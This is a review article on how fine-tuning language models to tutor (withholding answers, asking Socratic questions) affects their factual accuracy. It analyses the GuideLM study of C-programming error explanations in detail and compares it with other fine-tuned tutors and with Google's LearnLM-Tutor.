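# Pedagogical fine-tuning and factual accuracy in language-model tutors

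## How language models are fine-tuned to teach and how their accuracy is measured

A language-model tutor is a chatbot that helps a student work through a problem in conversation. Developers can build one by writing instructions for a general-purpose model or by pedagogical fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it asks questions, gives hints and holds back the answer. Fine-tuning can also change the model's accuracy. In some studies the tutor made more errors than its base model (the model before fine-tuning), explained concepts less correctly or left more out, while in others it was at least as accurate. The size of the change depends a good deal on what the researchers counted as accuracy and what they compared the tutor with.

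### Why developers fine-tune tutors

General-purpose models tend to give students the answer. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave to students in a university course on AI. They found that 55.2% of the replies contained a complete solution that the student could use directly, and another 40.3% explained an approach. About 2% were hints or questions that sent the student back to the problem. The true share of complete solutions is probably higher, because in a hand-labelled sample of 300 replies the automatic classifier mistook 57 solutions for explanations and made the opposite mistake only 9 times. The model had been told only to be a helpful assistant, not to teach, so these figures describe its default behaviour.

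*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) traces this default to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Human annotators produce the training data under instructions that favour complete answers in as few turns as possible, so the training rewards a model for giving students the answer when they ask for it.

Instructing a model to withhold the answer helps, but the model does not always comply. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, describe a conversation with a study chatbot whose developers had told it to guide students and not reveal solutions. It gave hints until the student demanded the answer, and then gave the answer. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, built a tutor for two programming courses and reports that a prompt alone does not reliably stop a capable model from giving the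 answer when a frustrated student presses it. One conversation and one developer's experience are limited evidence, and general models now differ widely. When Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEdu*, tested several of them on scaffolding, Claude Opus 5 won 88% of its comparisons and GPT-5.4 won 6%, so the case for fine-tuning is much stronger for some base models than for others.

Scaffolding is support that lets a student take the next step without being given the answer. Suppose a student solving 3(x + 4) = 21 writes 3x + 4 = 21 as the first line and gets x = 17/3. A tutor that gives the answer would reply, "The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so your first line should be 3x + 12 = 21. That gives 3x = 9, and x = 3." A tutor that scaffolds might reply, "Put x = 1 into 3(x + 4), and then into 3x + 4. Do you get the same number?" The student gets 15 and 7, and has a reason to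 look at the bracket again.

Both replies are correct. The second also shows the signals of scaffolding that Neagu and colleagues found common to four existing rubrics. It withholds the answer, addresses this student's mistake, includes a guiding question, gives a small hint instead of a full explanation, and stays on the problem.

Pisan cites a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly a thousand secondary-school students. Students with an unrestricted chatbot did better in practice than those without one, but worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot had Socratic guardrails also did better in practice, and they did no worse on the exam.

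### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect conversations in which a tutor responds well and train the model to reproduce the tutor's turns. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights so that the token in the example becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

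L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where x is the conversation so far, yₜ is token number t of the example reply, y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it, and θ for the weights. If the model gives the example's token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. SFT thus optimises likeness to the example replies.

The sum usually includes only the tutor's tokens. In *CoDAE*, Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on rewritten homework-help dialogues and found that without this restriction the models sometimes wrote the student's lines as well.

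Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, with one labelled as better. Here, the preferred reply might be the question about x = 1 and the rejected one the worked solution. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own reply, or holds a dialogue with a second language model that plays the student, without needing example replies to copy. A scoring rule set by the developer then assigns a reward, and training is designed to maximise the expected reward by making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward might, for example, increase when the simulated student goes on to solve the problem and decrease when the tutor has given the answer away.

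None of these objectives contains a term for truth, so training favours accuracy only if the example replies are correct, whoever labels the pairs checks them for errors, or the reward penalises false statements. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, an October 2026 synthesis of tutoring research, Adak, Hazra and colleagues argue that in preference training and RL, the judge, reward model or simulated learner that supplies the signal is part of the method rather than a neutral instrument.

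Prompting, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer places instructions ahead of the conversation, and deleting them restores the old behaviour. A bad prompt can make replies worse, but it doesn't remove the model's underlying abilities. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that let the model do algebra or programming, and the changes remain under every prompt. This is why a loss of accuracy is a particular worry with fine-tuned tutors.

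Developers disagree about whether fine-tuning is the better way to make a model teach. Perczel and colleagues turned to it after months of work on a prompted GPT-4 tutor, which they found was inconsistent even in simple habits, such as varying the number of questions or avoiding long blocks of text. Two of the three authors run Polygence, the tutoring company whose recorded sessions supplied the training data, so they have a commercial stake in the conclusion. Pisan leaves the model unchanged and enforces rules from outside it. An ordinary program caps how much help the tutor can give on an eight-step scale, a detector strips solution code from the reply, and a second model reviews risky replies. An instructor can inspect and change such rules without retraining anything. Liang and colleagues combine fine-tuning with prompting. They attached one of 20 written instructions to each training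 example, so that the same model learns to solve problems under one instruction and to scaffold under another.

### What papers mean by "accuracy"

"Accuracy" refers to at least five quantities, and a change in one need not change the others. The tutor in the algebra example might reply only, "What does the 3 multiply?"

| Quantity | What it measures | The bare question |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Whether the statements in the reply are true, including those about the problem and the student's work | No errors, because it states nothing |
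| Conceptual accuracy | Whether the reply explains the underlying concept correctly | Explains nothing; a strict grader fails it |
| Completeness | Whether the explanation includes all the critical information | Very low |
| Solving ability | How often the model itself reaches the right answer | The reply gives no evidence |
| Student solve rate | How often the student solves the problem after the dialogue | Depends on the student |

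A model that learns to ask more and explain less can therefore gain in factual accuracy and lose in conceptual accuracy and completeness, with no change in what it can work out. Conversely, a tutor that gives students the solutions will raise the student solve rate, since they only have to copy, but may lower its own factual accuracy because each extra sentence it writes could be false.

Solving ability is also a poor guide to whether a tutor's reply is true. A tutor may reach x = 3 but wrongly tell the student that the mistake was in the subtraction. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) treats such cases as factual errors, meaning that the tutor gets numbers from the task wrong or invents details of the student's solution. Solving ability is a poor guide to teaching ability as well. GPT-5.4 won 6% of its scaffolding comparisons but scored 93% on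 questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, close to Claude Opus 5's 97%.

Some rubrics mix correctness with other qualities. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, rate replies to students' mistakes on eight dimensions, none of which covers factual accuracy alone. One records whether the tutor reveals the final answer, correct or not. Another covers guidance, which has to be both correct and relevant, so a false hint and a true but useless one can receive the same mark.

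CoDAE (Yuan and colleagues) uses the heading "accuracy" for answer leakage, which is how often the tutor directly provides the final answer, so lower is better. For Llama 3.1, leakage rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.51 after training on the fullest data set. The trained tutor therefore gave the answer away in about half of its replies, a worse result that the heading could lead readers to mistake for a large improvement. The other columns rate clarity, progression of reasoning, helpfulness and scaffolding, and none of them measures whether the tutor's statements are true.

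Yuan and colleagues' results only weakly support their claim that fine-tuning generally reduced disclosure. Across four base models and four training sets, disclosure fell in 6 of the 16 fine-tuned versions, rose in 8 and stayed level in 2. The clearest improvement was in Gemma 2, where disclosure fell from 0.10 to 0.06.

TeachLM leaves correctness out of its benchmarks altogether. Perczel and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on transcripts from an archive of more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one tutoring, then let each tutor talk with simulated students. They scored six things:

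- the student's share of the words
- the length of the tutor's turns
- the number of questions in a turn that asks any
- the number of turns before the tutor wraps up
- how much the tutor finds out about the student's background
- whether it checks the student's coding skills before a coding project

Fine-tuning brought the models closer to human tutors on these six measures. Students' share of the talk doubled, and dialogues had 50% more turns. The paper calls the measures proxies and says that optimising for them would not guarantee good teaching. They don't check accuracy, so a tutor could score just as well while explaining statistics wrongly throughout. Explaining subject matter and giving technical guidance took up about a quarter of the time in the human sessions, so the measures leave a good part of the work unchecked for accuracy.

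The wider literature has a similar slant. Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies published through August 2026 by the strongest claim about learners each supports. Of these, 76 (86.4%) reached at least the level of pedagogical quality, such as ratings of hints or feedback. Only 27 showed an effect on later behaviour or task success, 10 measured learning in real students, and 1 tested transfer to new material or delayed retention. The synthesis defines pedagogical evaluation as evaluation that goes beyond answer correctness and has no category for whether a tutor's statements are true, so it cannot show how many of the 15 studies that trained a tutor also checked for a loss of accuracy.

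### What a fair comparison needs

To find out what fine-tuning did, researchers have to compare the tutor with the model it came from. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) give an example in *The learner who does not learn*, though they measured how well lesson plans adapt to a learner, not whether the plans were true. They built an index that scores each choice in a plan of five activities, and fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on the choices that maximised it. On the 30 weakest cases, the index rose from +0.05 to +0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1, but the mean rating from 31 educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Because the index scored every activity separately, the best-scoring plan repeated one choice five times, and the fine-tuned model wrote such plans in every case.

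The original plans, however, had come from a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers therefore ran Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning on the same cases, with the same prompt and generation settings. Its plans matched Gemini's almost exactly on the index and in variety, so the change of model probably did not cause the fall. No educator rated these plans, so the drop in ratings still comes from comparing the fine-tuned Qwen with Gemini.

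Comparing a tutor with its own starting model can mislead if that model has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues made this comparison for each of their tutors, and solving and scaffolding scores both rose. Their 27-billion-parameter tutor went from 91.6% to 94.9% on the entrance examination and from 57.2% to 78.7% on scaffolding. The 4-billion-parameter tutor went from 20.4% to 75.8% on scaffolding, but its starting checkpoint was labelled "Base", which normally means a model without instruction training. Ordinary instruction training might have produced part of that gain.

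The tuned and untuned tutors also need the same prompt. If only the fine-tuned tutor receives an instruction to give hints, the comparison mixes the effects of the instruction and the training. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by using one prompt to instruct every version, tuned or not, to guide without revealing the answer.

Raters should not know which model wrote which reply, since a rater who expects the fine-tuned tutor to be better may rate it higher. In the lesson-plan study, the educators did not know about the change, and their ratings of eight plans that stayed the same across both rounds barely moved (4.39, then 4.51), so they had not become harsher. Many studies replace human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that grades the replies. LLM judges are cheap, but Adak and colleagues note that they do not reproduce human labels on every dimension, and Pisan lists known biases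 towards longer answers and towards a model's own output. The length bias can count against fine-tuned tutors, which often write less than their base models. Giving the judge a gold solution, a known correct answer, removes one source of error because the judge no longer has to solve the problem itself.

Finally, measuring accuracy reliably takes enough replies. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, report 1.24 errors per thousand words for a Llama base model and 1.47 for a Qwen one. Each figure is based on a single error, in 804 and 679 words respectively, so one more error would have doubled it. Comparing percentages is easier but still takes many replies. If two tutors are both right 90% of the time and a researcher samples 100 replies from each, their scores will often differ by several percentage points by chance, and a gap of up to about 8 points would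 not be unusual. With 1,000 replies from each, that margin falls to less than 3 points.

A percentage-point change is the difference between two percentages, while a relative change divides that difference by the starting value. In CoDAE, Gemma 2's disclosure rate fell from 10% to 6%, a drop of 4 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms. Llama 3.1's rose from 19% to 51%, an increase of 32 points, or 168%. When accuracy is near 100%, a small drop in percentage points can be a large relative increase in errors. A tutor that falls from 98% to 96% correct loses 2 percentage points but makes twice as many errors.

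## GuideLM: explaining C programming errors with a fine-tuned GPT-4o

GuideLM is a tutor for beginning C programmers. Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) built it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, and built a smaller version, GuideLM-mini, from GPT-4o mini. *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education* (Ross, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) compares each tutor with its own base model under the same prompt. The academics who marked the replies did not know which model had written them. The study therefore meets several of the conditions for a fair comparison. Both tutors were more concise than their base models and somewhat more Socratic, but they made more errors, explained concepts less correctly and left more out. The academics still ranked GuideLM first more often than any other model.

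### The Debugging C Compiler

A compiler translates a programmer's code into a program that a computer can run, and reports any errors it finds. Beginners often cannot understand these reports. UNSW built the Debugging C Compiler (DCC) for its introductory courses, with simpler messages and extra checks that continue while the program runs. DCC reports compile-time errors, such as a missing semicolon, before the program starts, and run-time errors while it is running. To explain a run-time error, a tutor has to work out what the program had done up to that point.

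In 2023 the team added a command that sends the student's code and the error message to a language model, then GPT-3.5, and prints the model's explanation. *dcc --help* (Taylor, Renzella and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that creates an array (a numbered list) of ten integers, fills positions 1 to 9 in a loop, and then prints position 0, which never received a value. With an ordinary compiler the program ran and printed 0, while DCC stopped it and pointed to the faulty line. GPT-3.5's explanation included an instruction to add the line `numbers[0] = 0;`, which does remove the error. However, the prompt had included an instruction not to provide code, and the explanation did not mention that the loop started one position too late.

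GPT-3.5 often ignored this instruction. Four reviewers marked 400 of its explanations and found that 48% of those for compile-time errors and 49% of those for run-time errors gave too much help by including code. The explanations were conceptually correct for 90% of compile-time errors but only 75% of run-time errors, and complete for 72% of compile-time errors but only 39% of run-time errors.

Harvard had the same trouble with the chatbot for CS50, its introductory computing course. The developers had told it not to write solutions, but *Improving AI in CS50* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) reports code blocks in 22% of its replies, across some 10 million messages. Not every block was a solution, but the share rose from 20% to 25% when the course moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so a newer base model did not solve the problem.

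The UNSW team turned to fine-tuning. In UNSW's *Teach them how to fish* (2024), Alexandra Vassar, one of the developers, said the aim was a model that leads students to the solution instead of giving it to them.

### Training on 528 forum answers

Vassar, Renzella and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions from the university's course forums and the answers that paid tutors had written there. In *Towards Pedagogical LLMs with Supervised Fine Tuning for Computing Education*, they report that an early version had "prohibitive quality issues", which led them to check the training data by hand. A second version, trained on the checked data, was much better. One of its replies, about uninitialized variables, ended by asking how the student might make sure that every variable gets a starting value. The team compared this version with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 50 student questions and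 judged its replies concise and similar in content, but left rigorous measurement of quality for later.

GuideLM used the same approach and added that measurement. Ross and colleagues started with about 13,000 question-and-answer pairs from introductory programming courses. A script removed names, email addresses, student numbers, links and the templates students fill in when posting a question. Five senior teaching assistants each read a random sample of 500 pairs. They kept a pair only if the answer was correct and helpful, made sense on its own, was formal without being dismissive, and offered suggestions without a complete fix. The pair also had to be about C, common bugs or style, and could not reveal details of assessed work.

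Of the pairs sampled, 528 (21%) met all the criteria, 53% had wrong or unsuitable answers, and 25% were not applicable, mostly because they concerned course administration. Since 528 is 21% of 2,500, the five samples apparently did not overlap, so each answer was probably checked for correctness by only one teaching assistant.

The answers that passed still contained typing and grammar mistakes. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a grammar corrector, fixed these and put the code into a standard format. Ross and colleagues do not report checking whether these edits changed the meaning of any answer. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on OpenAI's platform, which cost US$250 in total for the two tutors.

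The training examples were tutors' answers to questions that students had typed in a forum, but the task in DCC takes a different form. The model receives a whole program, a compiler message and, for run-time errors, the values of the variables, and has to find the fault itself. None of the selection criteria required an example answer to find a fault in this way.

### What the academics found

For the evaluation, Ross and colleagues drew 400 real student errors at random from DCC's records, 200 of each kind. GuideLM, GuideLM-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each wrote an explanation for every error. All four received the same prompt, with instructions to act as a tutor helping a student and not to fix the program or give code.

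Three academics with experience of the course divided the errors among themselves. For each error, they saw the four explanations without the models' names, marked nine properties of each as true or false, and ranked the four from best to worst. Beforehand, they had marked twelve other responses together to agree on a standard.

The table shows the change from each base model to the tutor made from it. A plus sign means the property increased, which is worse for undesirable properties such as "inaccuracy present" and "overhelpful". The figures are probably percentage points, although Ross and colleagues print them as percentages.

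| Property | GuideLM, compile-time | GuideLM-mini, compile-time | GuideLM, run-time | GuideLM-mini, run-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptually accurate | −9.0 | −13.8 | −18.3 | −19.7 |
| Inaccuracy present | +19.3 | +28.3 | +25.4 | +30.3 |
| Suggestions correct (following them would solve the problem) | −11.0 | −20.0 | −21.8 | −31.7 |
| Relevant to the error | −8.3 | −10.3 | −15.5 | −19.0 |
| Relevant to the novice | −11.0 | −13.1 | −14.1 | −17.6 |
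| Complete explanation | −17.9 | −28.3 | −33.8 | −45.8 |
| Overhelpful | −4.8 | −31.7 | −12.7 | −16.2 |
| Economy of words | +57.2 | +56.6 | +58.4 | +59.2 |
| Socratic guidance | +5.5 | +10.3 | +10.6 | +25.4 |

Fine-tuning made both tutors worse on all six properties that concern accuracy, relevance or completeness. The declines were always larger for run-time errors than for compile-time errors, and always larger for GuideLM-mini than for GuideLM. GPT-3.5 had also done worse on run-time errors, so fine-tuning did the most harm on the kind of error that language models already handled less well.

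The largest change by far was in economy of words, which raters marked true if an explanation conveyed all the necessary information in as few words as possible. Overhelpfulness, the behaviour that had prompted the project, changed much less. For compile-time errors, GuideLM was overhelpful 4.8 points less often than GPT-4o, while its conceptual accuracy fell by 9.0 points. GuideLM-mini cut overhelpful replies to compile-time errors by 31.7 points, but its suggestions were correct 20 points less often.

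### How large the losses are

The published sample size does not match these figures. If the raters had marked 200 explanations per model for each kind of error, every figure in the table would be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, but only 7 of the 36 are. All 18 compile-time figures match a whole number of explanations out of 145 (for example, 13 out of 145 is 9.0%), and no other sample size up to 200 fits them all. For run-time errors, 17 of the 18 figures match a sample of 142. The exception, 58.4% for economy of words, is 0.1 percentage points away from a match and may be a rounding slip.

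The most likely explanation is that the published figures cover 145 compile-time and 142 run-time errors, or 287 in all instead of 400. This is an inference from the arithmetic. Ross and colleagues do not mention any missing ratings.

The same pattern suggests that the figures are percentage points. If they were relative changes, they would depend on the base models' scores, which presumably varied from row to row, so they would not all fit one sample size.

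In their abstract, Ross and colleagues say that fine-tuning caused "a slight reduction in general accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with their table. If the figures are percentage points, at least 25.4% of GuideLM's explanations of run-time errors contained an inaccuracy, a minimum that assumes GPT-4o made none. At most 66.2% were complete. For GuideLM-mini, at least 30.3% contained an inaccuracy and at most 54.2% were complete. In the abstract, Ross and colleagues also present an 8% increase in Socratic guidance as a success. That is GuideLM's average over the two kinds of error. By the same average, its conceptual accuracy fell by about 14 points and inaccuracies rose by about 22. Later in the paper, they do describe the result as a trade-off between teaching and accuracy.

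Some of the added inaccuracies were probably minor. For compile-time errors, the share of GuideLM's explanations with an inaccuracy rose by 19.3 points, but conceptual accuracy fell by only 9.0 points, so the raters must have judged some explanations conceptually accurate despite a new mistake, perhaps a wrong line number. The fall in correct suggestions is more serious, because a student who follows a wrong suggestion still has a broken program and may also start to doubt code that was right.

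Chance could account for some of the smaller changes. Take GuideLM's 9.0-point fall in conceptual accuracy on compile-time errors, the smallest fall on that property. The calculation needs GPT-4o's own score, which the table does not give. Suppose it was 90%, the same as GPT-3.5's in 2023, which puts GuideLM at 81%. For two independent samples of 145, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/145 + 0.81 × 0.19/145) ≈ 0.080

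The fall is then 9.0 points, and the true figure is plausibly between 1 and 17 points. If GPT-4o's score was nearer 80%, the range would include zero. Both models explained the same errors, and an error that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so pairing the two explanations of each error would probably give a narrower range. That calculation would need the individual marks.

The larger losses are well beyond what chance would likely produce. For two independent samples of 142, the margin of error is at most 11.6 points whatever the base model's score, so the 25.4-point rise in run-time inaccuracies has a range of about 14 to 37 points. GuideLM's 5.5-point gain in Socratic guidance on compile-time errors is much less certain, because its margin of error is about 8 points and the true gain could be zero.

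### Why the raters preferred GuideLM

The raters ranked GuideLM first among the four models for 44.6% of compile-time errors and 32.6% of run-time errors, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Neither share fits the inferred sample sizes exactly, perhaps because some rankings were incomplete. GuideLM was a clear favourite on compile-time errors and had a smaller lead on run-time errors, where it had also lost more accuracy.

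A tutor can make more mistakes than its rivals and still rank first most often, because the share of first places measures only how often it was the best of the four. Up to 80.7% of GuideLM's explanations of compile-time errors may have been free of inaccuracies, and these could account for all of its first places. The explanations with mistakes could have come last every time without changing GuideLM's 44.6% share of first places. Ross and colleagues do not report rankings separately for explanations with mistakes, so a reader cannot tell whether this happened.

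Style probably also had a large effect on the rankings. The nine true-or-false properties are unweighted, but an academic ranking four explanations has to decide how much each property matters. Economy of words changed by nearly 60 points, far more than any other property, and is visible at a glance. An academic might reasonably prefer a short hint with a small error to a long, correct explanation that solves the exercise for the student.

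The raters may have identified the models even without their names. The earlier fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 had a distinctively informal style, and GuideLM's explanations were so much more concise than GPT-4o's that an experienced rater could often have guessed which model wrote each one. Ross and colleagues do not say whether the three academics belonged to the team, as three of the four reviewers in the 2023 study did. If they did, they also knew what the fine-tuning was meant to achieve.

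*Narrowing the Gap* (Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, found a similar gap between preference and correctness. Four experienced teachers marked and ranked explanations from eight sources for 100 C errors. They judged 86% of DCC's old explanations, which came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini, to be technically correct, compared with 74% of those from Qwen3-4B, a small open model without fine-tuning. Yet they ranked DCC's explanations no higher on average (5.67 against 5.50, where 1 is best and 8 is worst). They found only 35% of DCC's explanations clear, compared with 59% of Qwen3-4B's. DCC's explanations also lacked the three-part structure that all the others shared, which may have affected their ranking.

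Preferences also depend on who is asked. Liu and colleagues had 29 CS50 teaching fellows compare two prompts for the chatbot, the existing one and one that told it to ask leading questions instead of diagnosing errors. On debugging questions, the staff as a whole favoured the existing prompt by 53% to 46%, but those with at least two semesters of teaching experience favoured the leading-question prompt by 52% to 46%. A ranking by three academics may therefore not match the preferences of a wider group of teachers.

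A rater who knows C can spot a false statement, discount it and still value the question that follows. A beginner who asks for help because they don't understand the error is much less likely to notice that the explanation is wrong. The raters' preference is good evidence that GuideLM sounds like a tutor, but it doesn't show that the lost accuracy is harmless to students.

GuideLM's loss of accuracy matters for other projects that evaluate tutors by preference. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CS50's chatbot, on 50 curated conversations, and on their evaluation platform staff choose which of two responses is pedagogically sounder. Staff can add written comments but are not asked to mark factual errors separately. A tutor that had lost as much accuracy as GuideLM could do well in such a comparison.

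### Comparisons the study did not make

Ross and colleagues show that accuracy fell after this fine-tuning, but not that learning to teach caused the fall. They attribute it to a known effect of introducing new data, citing research on new knowledge and hallucination, but they did not test this. A useful control would have been a third version of GPT-4o, trained on the same number of correct forum answers that gave the solution away. If it had lost as much accuracy as GuideLM, the cause would lie in training on a few hundred human-written forum answers. If it had lost less, the teaching style would be the more likely cause.

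The study also lacks a comparison with a better prompt. The shared prompt told the models not to give code but did not ask them to be brief or pose questions, even though the raters scored both. GPT-4o may have scored poorly on economy of words partly because the prompt did not ask for a short answer.

Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, tested how much a prompt alone can do. They gave each model faulty C programs from an introductory course at the University of Auckland, along with corrected versions. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 411 words on average, and experts judged 81.7% of its feedback correct. With a more detailed prompt, they instructed it to describe the bugs and their fixes first and then write a friendly, Socratic hint of one or two sentences. The hints averaged 36 words, and 96.7% were correct. Only 6.7% gave the fix,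 compared with 96.7% of the feedback under the basic prompt. The test covered just 30 programs, but it suggests that a capable model can become brief and Socratic without losing accuracy. GuideLM would have had to beat GPT-4o with a similar prompt to show that fine-tuning was worthwhile.

Ross and colleagues apparently had only one rater for each explanation, and they report no figure for agreement between raters. In the 2023 study, whose method they adapted, all four reviewers rated the same tenth of the sample. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56 for conceptual accuracy and 0.45 for whether an inaccuracy was present. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

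This weakness probably did not cause the losses. Each rater marked all four models' explanations of the same error, so a strict rater would have lowered every model's scores. Random marking mistakes would usually shrink a real difference, and would be unlikely to produce 24 losses in a row on the six accuracy, relevance and completeness properties.

The gains in teaching style are more doubtful. Lee Solano and colleagues used a related statistic to measure agreement among their four experienced teachers. It was 0.84 for technical correctness and 0.56 for completeness, but −0.12 for Socratic guidance, which is worse than chance. Agreement was this low even though their definition of Socratic guidance was stricter than GuideLM's, requiring at least one relevant guiding question or statement. The losses in the GuideLM study are thus in properties that people can judge fairly consistently, but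 one of its two main gains, in Socratic guidance, is not.

Finally, the study did not measure learning. Students might learn more from a short hint than from a complete explanation because they have to think harder, even if the hint is sometimes wrong. They might also learn less, and ratings by academics cannot show which is true.

### Fine-tuned models that became more accurate

Fine-tuning did not lower accuracy in two other studies of C programming. Lee Solano and colleagues, a group that includes two members of the GuideLM team, replaced the forum answers with explanations written by GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, for 40,000 real DCC errors. They prompted GPT-4.1 to restate the error in plain language, suggest causes and give a hint, without writing the solution in code. They then fine-tuned three open models on these explanations and compared each with its base model under the same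 prompt. The table shows the share of explanations that the teachers marked as having each property.

| Model | Technically correct, before → after | Nothing incorrect or irrelevant, before → after | Complete, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% → 88% | 45% → 78% | 58% → 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% → 89% | 61% → 84% | 59% → 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% → 92% | 82% → 85% | 78% → 79% |

The two small models improved a great deal, and the largest stayed about the same. The small models also became more Socratic and less often gave away too much, so their teaching and accuracy improved together. A panel of three LLM judges, which marked explanations of 8,000 errors, found the same pattern for correctness. The panel disagreed with the teachers on completeness, where its score for Qwen3-32B fell from 63% to 38%. But its completeness marks hardly agreed with the teachers' (0.05 on the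 same statistic), so the fall is weak evidence that the explanations became less complete. The group presented the work in 2026 at SIGCSE, a computing education conference, as *Fine-Tuning Open-Source Models as a Viable Alternative to Proprietary LLMs*.

Several things could explain the difference from GuideLM. The new training set was about 75 times larger, and its examples had the same form as the task. The small models were trained on the output of a much more accurate model, whereas GPT-4o was trained on forum posts by teaching assistants. GPT-4.1's explanations were correct 92% of the time in the teachers' sample, the same as Qwen3-32B's before fine-tuning, which may be why Qwen3-32B gained nothing. The study does show that a model can learn to withhold the solution without a measurable loss of correctness.

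Pădurean and colleagues found an even larger gain with much less polished data. They asked students in the Auckland course to act as tutors and write feedback on faulty programs, and collected about 1,900 usable pieces. In a sample of 300, only 77.3% were correct. With the basic prompt, fine-tuning on this feedback raised the share of correct feedback from 56.7% to 86.7% for Llama3-8B and from 55.0% to 88.3% for Phi3-3.8B, a small Microsoft model. The feedback also became much shorter, with Llama3-8B's average length falling from 256 words to 48.

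Those gains are hard to compare with GuideLM's losses. The models were tested on the same 30 faulty programs that the students had written about, so they had seen an average of more than 60 pieces of feedback on each program during training. They also received a corrected version of every program, whereas GuideLM had to find the fault on its own. Fine-tuning also did not teach them to withhold much, since Llama3-8B still gave the fix in 71.7% of cases and Phi3-3.8B in 98.3%. Still, the result shows that shorter replies and imperfect training data do not always lower accuracy.

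### The classroom trial and the 2024 base models

Ross and colleagues announced in 2025 that GuideLM and GuideLM-mini were already in an A/B test, in which different students receive explanations from different models. They hoped to learn how Socratic guidance affects students' problem-solving and retention. As of January 2026, DCC's publication list, *Papers*, contained no results from this test and still listed the GuideLM study as a preprint. The effect of the less accurate explanations on students therefore remains unknown.

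The base models are also old. OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024 (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024), and much stronger models have since replaced it. A newer model might lose less accuracy in the same training, or more, and GuideLM's figures don't show which. GPT-4o lost less than the weaker GPT-4o mini on every accuracy measure, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

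Ross and colleagues pointed out that developers must repeat the fine-tuning whenever the base model changes, which has now become a practical problem. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-serve customers on 6 January 2027, and on 14 January it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with all versions fine-tuned from them. After that, other researchers will have little chance of repeating the comparison with the original models.

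## LearnLM-Tutor: Google's check for lost accuracy

The year before the GuideLM study appeared, Google tested its own tutor, LearnLM-Tutor, for lost accuracy. The tutor was a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.0, one of Google's general-purpose models. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) compared the tutor with its base model on standard benchmarks, then had people check individual replies from tutoring conversations. They found no significant difference on either test. The check of individual replies makes a loss as large as GuideLM's very unlikely, but it covered too few replies to rule out a smaller one.

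### The training data

Jurenka and colleagues first tried to make Gemini teach by prompting. This worked for simple habits, such as asking for a student's grade level and choosing suitable vocabulary. But they found most teaching too nuanced to spell out in instructions, and the results were inconsistent. They then turned to supervised fine-tuning of all the model's parameters, training Gemini 1.0 on tutoring examples after it had gone through Google's general fine-tuning, which included reinforcement learning from human preferences. The team left reinforcement learning for teaching to later versions.

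Google's researchers knew of only four public datasets of human tutoring, all with limitations, so they made their own. For the role-played dialogues, one language model played the tutor and another the student. When the student model made a deliberate mistake, the software added a note to the tutor model's prompt that there was an error to find. The researchers then filtered and edited the dialogues by hand.

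For mathematics, the team turned problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems with human-written step-by-step solutions, into tutoring dialogues. Suppose a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 20. The written solution is 12 × 5 = 60, then 60 − 20 = 40. In the dialogue, the tutor first asks how many pencils the teacher bought and then how many are left. A language model wrote the student's replies, some right and some wrong, and another model smoothed the wording of the whole conversation.

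Jurenka and colleagues say that the human solutions gave them "much greater assurance of correctness". People had already worked out the steps and numbers for the converted dialogues, so the models mostly supplied wording. In a role-played dialogue, the model has to work out the mathematics as it writes, and fine-tuning then trains the new tutor on any mistake the editors miss. The model that smoothed the wording of the converted dialogues could still have changed a number, and the team gives no error rate for the finished dialogues.

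Teachers also helped write a small number of "golden" conversations that demonstrated all the behaviours the tutor was meant to learn. They used a language model for ideas and draft replies, then edited the results. Training gave these conversations extra weight. The rest of the data was safety examples specific to teaching. According to Jurenka and colleagues, the examples with more human input taught style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the more synthetic ones taught substance, such as how to identify and correct a mistake.

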